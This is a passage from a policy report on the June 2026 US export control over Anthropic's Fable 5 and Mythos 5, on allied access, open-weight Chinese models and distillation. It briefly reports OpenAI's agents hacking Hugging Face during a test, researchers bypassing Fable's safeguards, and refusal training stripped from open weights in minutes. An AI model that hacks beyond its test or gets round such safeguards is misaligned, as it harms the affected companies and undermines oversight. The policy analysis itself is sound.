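UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power. Some MPs were uneasy about voluntary commitments before the dispute. On 4 September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, the chair of a Commons committee asked the government whether those commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

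A British law would solve only part of the problem. It could require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but it could not make the American government allow the model to leave the United States. In June the Commerce Department used an export control to keep two Anthropic models from foreigners, which gave companies good reason to take White House requests seriously even if no law obliged them to comply. Britain therefore needs the consent of both the company and Washington, and its agreements with the companies secure at most the companies' consent.

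Voluntary access has advantages. Britain was testing unreleased models within about a year of founding its institute, without waiting for legislation or a treaty. The dispute also ended quickly, whereas governments took four years to agree on the main fixes to Wassenaar's intrusion software control. But the informality also let the White House interrupt access without giving notice or publishing its reasons, and it could do so again. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the new understanding would last, he said that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

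A month before the dispute, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey had recommended that Britain negotiate guarantees of access directly with other governments and list the loss of frontier AI among its official national risks. A guarantee could set a deadline for the American review and require Washington to explain any refusal. But Washington would give up some of its freedom to act, and Britain has no frontier developer of its own whose models it could offer in exchange.

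Britain has expertise, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to do more work that doesn't depend on early access to models, such as research into how to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. That would make the institute more useful to its partners and less vulnerable to another interruption in access, but it couldn't replace testing the newest models.

Most members of the international network are in a weaker position than Britain. Bloomberg describes UK AISI as the best-funded government body of its kind, and smaller institutes depend partly on what it and CAISI choose to share. While Britain lacked access to Mythos 5.1, it had no test results of its own on that model to give them.

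## The June 2026 export control on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The same rule applied to a European cyber defence agency and the Chinese army. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, this was the first time the United States had enforced an export control on access to an AI model. The order lasted 18 days. Three months after it was issued, the White House asked two companies to hold new models back from Britain.

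### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Mythos is Anthropic's most capable class of model, best known for finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claimed in June that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. OpenAI has released several new models since then.

Defenders can use the model to search their own systems' code for weaknesses. The consultancy Booz Allen says that one of its analysts used an early version, Mythos Preview, to review eight working systems with 138 collections of code in 12 days. A review of that size used to take a larger team several months, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). An attacker with the same code would need only one unfixed flaw.

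Anthropic therefore did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. In early April it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme that helps defenders fix widely used software before attackers have comparable tools. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it expected other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Losing even a few weeks mattered because the defenders' head start was so short.

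By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Some of them reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of varying or unknown severity for April to July. The partners counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been fixed. Anthropic says checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so the total is better evidence of how fast the model finds flaws than of improved security.

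On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to DigitalToday, the Financial Times named NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the South Korean companies Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom among the newcomers. Besides South Korea, the countries on its list were Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

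The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an agreement in early June to give ENISA Mythos 5, but The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reports that the two sides were apparently still negotiating terms. ENISA could have had the model for at most a few days before the order came.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Reuters cited a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had also approved the release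 (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before supplying the models to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff, but not to permanent residents.

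Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign. Customers sign up with an email address and don't have to state their nationality. They can also hide their location with a virtual private network, as the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. Even a perfect location check would have missed a French engineer working in San Francisco. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone, Americans included. Some early testers, such as Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

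After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. His letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

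On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. His letter, which Reuters saw, recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with an improved safeguard that also blocked more harmless requests.

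The commitment on future models lets Washington seek a say in later releases without issuing another order. Anthropic also made its own promises, including to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance the frontier and to provide computing power for government research.

Withdrawing the export control did not immediately give allied defenders access to Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to extend access to the other American and international Glasswing partners. People in France could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, but a French company that ran critical infrastructure might still have been waiting for Mythos 5, the version meant for defenders.

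### Why the order covered allies

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company in private that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect without a public comment period. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter relied on two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second is a regulation against exports that risk reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

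Export control law can distinguish allies from adversaries. The Diffusion Rule put 18 allies in a favoured group, and BIS exempted Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines from its own controls. But those rules depend on where goods are going, whereas the June order also depended on a person's nationality. Even if the order had covered only Chinese and Russian users, Anthropic would have had to find them among all its customers that evening. So if the government wanted an immediate ban with no gaps, it had a practical reason for the wide scope in the case of Fable 5.

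This reason does not apply to Mythos 5, because only vetted organisations had that model and Anthropic knew who they were. The letter of 26 June showed that Commerce could exempt organisations by name and include their foreign staff, but it did so only for American organisations. Semafor reported that US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would justify checking each foreign partner, but it doesn't explain cutting them all off.

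The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Someone who uses Fable never sees the model's weights or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such use as releasing technology to the user. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release. It had also published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that generally left remote use of software outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

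The government could argue that customers can obtain some of the technology through distillation, but it is hard to see why that should make every answer from Fable a controlled release. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein gives the government a better argument. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might count as controlled technology. This would support restricting dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on the whole model, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop them.

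Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the control a week later, but in late July Rasser still called the legal question unsettled.

### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. He said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. In his telling, the order was a last resort. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless writes that the reasoning behind such an order is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later.

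This reasoning makes sense if the weakness really gave ordinary customers Mythos's hacking abilities. The public could buy Fable, so foreign intelligence services could have too, and even a few days' delay might have been harmful. Anthropic itself had warned for months about what Mythos could do.

But Anthropic denied that the weakness was serious. It said the report concerned a few minor software flaws, and that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. If this is right, the order kept almost nothing from adversaries. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

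Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a lot of revenue at stake. But it says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick's first letter gave no specific details of the security concern. On 18 June, in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked him for the evaluations behind the order and asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

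The government and Amazon both had other interests that made the decision harder to trust. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amazon, which supplied the report, is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops competing models. This doesn't prove that the government acted in bad faith, but it makes an independent check of Amazon's findings more important, and there is no public record of one before the order.

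On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about how serious the weakness was. The government's argument for acting quickly on 12 June is stronger than its argument about severity, because it could not be sure at the time how serious the weakness was. But the argument for speed applies only to Fable. The organisations using Mythos 5 already had a model with fewer safeguards and had no need to get around Fable's, so taking Mythos 5 away from allied defenders did nothing to fix the reported problem.

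### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a wider release, but the White House asked it to start with organisations the government had approved. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards broader availability within weeks.

OpenAI complied but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

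The request had much the same effect as Lutnick's annex but imposed no licence requirement. This avoided a shutdown, since OpenAI's existing models stayed on sale while the new one's release was delayed. It also left foreign governments with fewer options, because a private request has no formal procedure for an ally to apply for an exemption or appeal.

### What allies lost and how they responded

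The order cut off allied governments that share intelligence with the United States. Australian security agencies and Australian citizens working on AI in America could not use the models, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the G7 summit as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology.

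The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 1 July that it looked forward to "intensifying" discussions with Anthropic about access to Mythos, and that it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber model in the meantime. He added that the EU's laws were not up for negotiation in its technology talks with Washington. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The Dutch made the same objection in their response to the MATCH Act.

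These governments still wanted to work with the United States. The EU and several European countries had joined the Pax Silica coalition the week before, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments were deciding to use American technology where they could and to "build around what we can't".

The German Marshall Fund says the order damaged shared cyber defence. Mythos helps defenders only if they can rely on access to it, because finding flaws is just the start of a long job. An organisation that loses the model halfway through a review may have to return to slower methods while attackers keep looking for flaws. More than 100 senior American and allied cyber specialists called on Washington to lift the restrictions, and leading figures said the order had harmed the United States itself by pushing allies away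 and weakening collective defence.

American defenders could lose from this too. A hospital in Ohio and one in Lyon may run the same software, so a French team that finds and reports a flaw in it protects both. The suspension first stopped this work on both sides of the Atlantic, and the annex of 26 June restarted only the American work.

The harm is hard to measure. The German Marshall Fund names no attack that succeeded because of the suspension, and it thinks trust between European and American cyber specialists remained strong after years of joint operations. It expects a slower political effect, in which European governments move national security data to domestic systems while businesses keep buying American ones. As signs of this, it cites decisions by French and German domestic intelligence agencies to replace software from the American company Palantir. Such large purchases usually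 take months to arrange, so the June order probably did not cause these decisions, but it does give ministers a new reason to make similar ones. Chinese models that reportedly perform most of Fable 5's tasks also give some buyers another option.

### Rasser's proposal for graduated measures

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy organisation, thinks the government had too few choices in June. It could leave Fable on sale or use an emergency power that made Anthropic shut it down. He proposes that Congress create a review agency that would match its response to the danger.

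| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A fix and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Conditions on release, narrower access and more detailed records of use |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and compulsory fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other agencies |

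The agency would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release, mostly while the developer ran its own safety tests. If a serious problem emerged later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim against its existing results. It could then impose a temporary order, but would have to get independent confirmation and publish or issue a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and the company could challenge it in court.

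In June, Anthropic would have placed the problem in the table's first row, and Sacks would have placed it in the last. They would still have disagreed under the proposal, but specialists would have made the decision using test results, rather than a minister relying on a competitor's report. The dispute would not necessarily have ended sooner. A temporary order issued in mid-June could have lasted into July, longer than the actual 18 days, though the agency might have kept Mythos 5 available to vetted defenders in the meantime.

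Rasser expects the objection that industry would capture such an agency. He replies that private access to officials already has too much influence, since the June order began with one chief executive's report to a cabinet secretary. His safeguards include fixed terms for the agency's leaders, several competing outside testers, and funding from Congress instead of company fees.

A shortage of money and staff may be a bigger obstacle. He would build the agency around CAISI, which has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress estimates that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. CAISI has gained useful experience from more than 40 evaluations, but checking a disputed claim in 72 hours would still require specialists ready to start at once.

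A compulsory review would also slow some releases. Rasser thinks companies could plan for a scheduled 30-day review more easily than for a sudden shutdown of unknown length. He also argues that an American security certificate would help companies sell models abroad, as a standard federal approval has helped cloud companies sell to US agencies. That depends on foreign governments trusting the reviewers, and they may not if political appointees can overrule them.

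He proposes that allied governments first recognise one another's security evaluations, then adopt common test standards, and eventually align their export controls. He would add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan to the existing network of testing institutes. Companies would face fewer duplicate tests, and allies would learn more about the American models they use.

Recognising tests would not by itself give allies access to models. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release, but the order still covered Britain. Washington could use every step in Rasser's table and still reserve "controlled access" for American organisations. Allies would be better protected if the law also required the agency to consider vetted foreign defenders before restricting a model, a condition Rasser does not include.

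### Allied access in December 2026

Allied users can buy the newest public version, Fable 5.2, which went on sale through Anthropic's paid plans and the large American cloud services, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but passes requests in sensitive areas of cybersecurity or biology to a less capable model. Organisations that need the model's full abilities for defence must apply for Mythos through Project Glasswing or one of Anthropic's verification programmes, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026).

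There is no complete public list of the foreign organisations that have Mythos. What is known about the main allied cases is uneven.

| Ally | Organisation | Latest public information |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | UK AISI | Helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release; access to Mythos 5.1 and later versions unconfirmed |
| European Union | ENISA | The Commission was still seeking access on 1 July |
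| Japan | Daiichi Life | Has approval and plans to start as early as February 2027 |
| South Korea | Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom | Reported as new Glasswing partners in early June |
| Australia | Government security agencies | Lost access under the June order; current access unclear |

In the most recent case, the Japanese insurer Daiichi Life plans to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in systems that hold records on about 36.5 million customers. It would be the first Japanese insurer publicly known to have approval, according to CNA's *Japan's Daiichi Life to deploy Anthropic's Mythos for cyber defence, Nikkei reports*. It isn't clear whether the US government had any part in that approval.

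Since June Anthropic has also required customers to keep records of their use of Mythos and Fable for 30 days so that it can detect attacks. A foreign agency might hesitate to leave records of its own weaknesses with an American company. In November Anthropic began letting corporate customers store the usage records in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Its software scans the records every 15 minutes and warns the company of possible threats without revealing the original requests, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic разрешила клиентам хранить данные в собственном облаке*.

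American agencies gained a more direct route to Mythos on about 1 December, when Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified public-sector security teams on a version of Amazon's cloud built for US government work. Allied governments have no publicly known equivalent. In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, called for Australia to have priority access and said the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

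David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation that works on AI security, welcomed her proposal but said he understood why Washington wanted to be careful about who could use such powerful tools. Vetting and monitoring can address much of that concern, but they can't protect a foreign customer from another change in American policy, because Commerce kept the power to restrict access again when it withdrew the June order.

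## Open-weight models and distillation: capabilities from outside the coalition

On 16 June 2026, four days after the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Chinese company Z.ai published an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. It was weaker than the best American models but about as good at hacking as the best American models had been in February. Anyone could download it, including the people the order was meant to keep from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

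Export controls work on suppliers that the United States or its allies can reach, but these governments cannot stop a Chinese company from posting model weights online. If such a company can match a restricted American model within months, the restriction delays the spread of that capability by only those months. Its value then depends on what defenders do in that time. The restriction may also do harm, depending partly on whether allied users who lose access switch to the Chinese model.

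### Why nobody can recall a published model

Once a model's weights are public, people can run copies on their own machines and pass them on. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer then permanently loses the options it has with a closed model, such as closing accounts, repairing safeguards that someone has bypassed, or withdrawing the model.

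A developer can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this training stays in the published weights. But anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an earlier UK AISI finding that this takes a few dozen training examples and only minutes. Often the further training isn't necessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused only a few of UK AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers overcame those refusals with little effort.

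On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained in controlled environments to find software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, and admitted that it would have no control over what people did with the weights after release. It then published them under a licence that allows almost any use. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gave defenders early access, but for months rather than two weeks.

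The same permanence benefits honest users. An organisation can run an open-weight model without sending its data to the developer, and nobody can change or withdraw the model halfway through a project, an assurance that allied users of Fable and Mythos lacked in June.

### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. It compared models using an index that combines scores from many tests of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch found the latest date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. It counted the time since that date as the day's lag, then averaged the lags.

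The "clearly better" standard favors open models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's main score had to be higher than the older model's, the average lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier, but the scores are uncertain enough that the 5% test might count Kimi K2.6 as having caught up.

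Open-weight models may trail the best models by even more than six months. Epoch notes that they tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. American companies also don't always release their best models.

In July 2026, UK AISI published test results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro that covered only hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

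GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on the short tasks. On the network, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even at release. DeepSeek's lag on the network was therefore longer than the four to seven months that UK AISI reports overall.

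Price is not much of an obstacle. At advertised prices, one full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

CAISI, the American testing centre, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. It rated the model about level with Opus 4.6 in hacking and with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in general ability. The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

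| Measurement | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
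| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

These figures show no clear trend. UK AISI thinks the hacking gap has narrowed, because its internal tests of open models from 2025 showed a lag of 6 to 10 months. Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly, and its October figure for hacking is at the upper end of UK AISI's range. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

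A lag measured in months can also understate the difference in skill if the leading models have just improved sharply. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. It was still the best open-weight model the institutes had tested, and it completed the whole 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending that network, so the result applies more to small, poorly protected companies than to banks.

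Developers' own figures need more caution. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, which was higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On that test alone, there was no lag. Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is the better guide because it comes from an index that combines several hacking tests.

### Eighteen days and four to seven months

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. If UK AISI's lag held for them, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would appear between about 9 October 2026 and 9 January 2027, or 122 to 214 days after their release. The June order lasted 18 days:

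18 ÷ 122 ≈ 15%

18 ÷ 214 ≈ 8%

The order therefore covered 8% to 15% of the time the public would have waited for an open equivalent. A permanent order would have covered nearly all of that wait, but after that it would have made little difference to anyone willing to use a Chinese model.

This comparison holds only if open models catch up with Mythos as quickly as they caught up with its predecessors, and UK AISI warns against assuming that. Its comparison used closed models released up to February, and in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. American chip controls may also slow Chinese developers more as models need more computing power.

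The comparison also doesn't account for safeguards. Fable had safeguards against use in cyberattacks, so it would have refused many of a criminal's requests even without the order. He could remove the safeguards from a future open equivalent, so its release would matter more to him than losing Fable for 18 days did.

The same percentages are the share of their head start that most defenders lost because of the order. Foreign organisations that waited longer to regain access to Mythos 5 lost more.

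Hostile states are a separate problem because their governments can use models that their companies have not published, and measuring published models can't show how good the unpublished ones are.

### Distillation through ordinary accounts

Distillation requires only customer accounts, whereas stealing a model's weights requires breaking into the developer's computers or bribing an employee. The copying company sends the stronger model many questions about the work it wants its own model to learn, such as programming, and trains its model on the answers. Its model gains only the abilities those questions cover.

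Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Most leading American companies forbid customers to distill their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking this rule on a large scale, and OpenAI made similar allegations against DeepSeek and others in a memo to the House committee on China. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) breaks down the February accusations. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) describes a letter that Anthropic sent to US senators in June about a fourth company, Alibaba.

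| Anthropic's allegation | Company | Exchanges with Claude | False accounts |
|---|---|---:|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Included above |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |

DeepSeek, the best known of the four, accounts for less than 1% of the February total. The June figures average about 1,160 exchanges per account, or 14 to 15 a day over the roughly 80 days between early April and the letter. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so Anthropic would have had difficulty spotting such accounts by volume alone. It says that it identified the February campaigns from internet addresses, account data and patterns of behaviour, and that unnamed companies in the industry had seen similar activity.

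On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Researchers at Graphistry, a company that tested GLM-5.2's security skills, suggested that Z.ai had copied from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios treated this claim as unproven, and Z.ai did not reply to its questions (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

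The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. TechInformed reported in February that none of the three had responded publicly. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published its article on the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

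The Chinese government replied in September, after several US agencies issued a joint advisory on distillation. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and said American companies use distillation too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a reason to act against Chinese companies. Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts.

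The exchange counts come from Anthropic's own records. Even if accurate, they measure only how much these companies queried Claude, and a company could collect millions of answers and gain little from them. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions.

Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reports Anthropic's argument that the Chinese companies' progress depends in significant part on copying American models through distillation. Anthropic also argues that copying on this scale requires advanced chips, which makes it a reason to keep chip controls. Anthropic supported those controls long before it accused the companies of copying.

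The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind the American models at exploiting software flaws. One possible reason is that American companies' safeguards block many requests about hacking, so distillation would provide few useful answers to learn from. But Z.ai's training of GLM-5.3 weakens the case for treating distillation as the main danger. A developer with enough chips can train a model by having it attack real software and checking whether the attacks work, without using an American model.

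Closing the false accounts may still be worthwhile, and allied governments could help. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the accounts had to look as if they belonged to customers elsewhere. If some of the intermediaries were in allied countries, local authorities could investigate them more easily than U.S. authorities could.

A useful test would be whether the lag grows after American developers block most of this traffic. If Chinese models kept pace anyway, their progress would more likely be due to their developers' own research and computing power.

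### Do restrictions drive allies to Chinese models?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to AI may move the danger instead of reducing it. Most countries can't train a frontier model because they lack the chips, electricity and specialists. He expects that if they also lose access to other countries' models, people there will use AI through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, and turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Officials would then see less of what people do with AI.

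He doesn't want unrestricted openness. He proposes building controls into chips to verify how people use them, and creating an international institution with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. The chip controls would take years to have much effect because the chips already in use don't have them.

His evidence for displacement is indirect. He cites the smuggling of American chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people get around restrictions, but not that countries replace American models with Chinese ones. He is also writing about poorer countries with little computing power of their own. The Netherlands or Japan would have more alternatives, and would probably worry more about the security of Chinese software.

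Gomes also points out that customers have removed safeguards from closed models when the developer let them train the model further, and argues that a ban on open weights would therefore miss its target. But the developer of a closed model can stop allowing this, whereas nobody can take back published weights.

In the best-documented case of substitution, the American company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Safeguards on leading American models had stopped them from helping. Export controls didn't cause the switch, but an allied company that lost access to Mythos during an attack would have had the same reason to use a Chinese model.

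Such a company would have found few good American models to download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, scores 140.8 on Epoch's general index, far below Kimi K2.6's 151.6. The United States could give allies an alternative by publishing a better model, but hostile states and criminals could then download it too.

### What defenders can do with a delay

The reply to Gomes is that a delay of a few months can make a capability less dangerous. If defenders use a closed model to find and repair a flaw, an open model that finds the same flaw six months later is less useful to an attacker.

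There is some evidence that this happens. In June 2026, major organisations published about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). The timing fits Project Glasswing, whose partners had been using the model since about April, though other AI models may have contributed.

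But publishing a flaw shows attackers where to look, and users aren't protected until they install the fix. Epoch tested this with GLM-5.3 in October. Firefox's developers had published the code for some security fixes before sending users the update. From that code, GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attack needed only one click from the user. As such models spread, the time between publishing a fix and installing it becomes more dangerous, so the rush of fixes after Mythos created some new risk as well as removing old ones.

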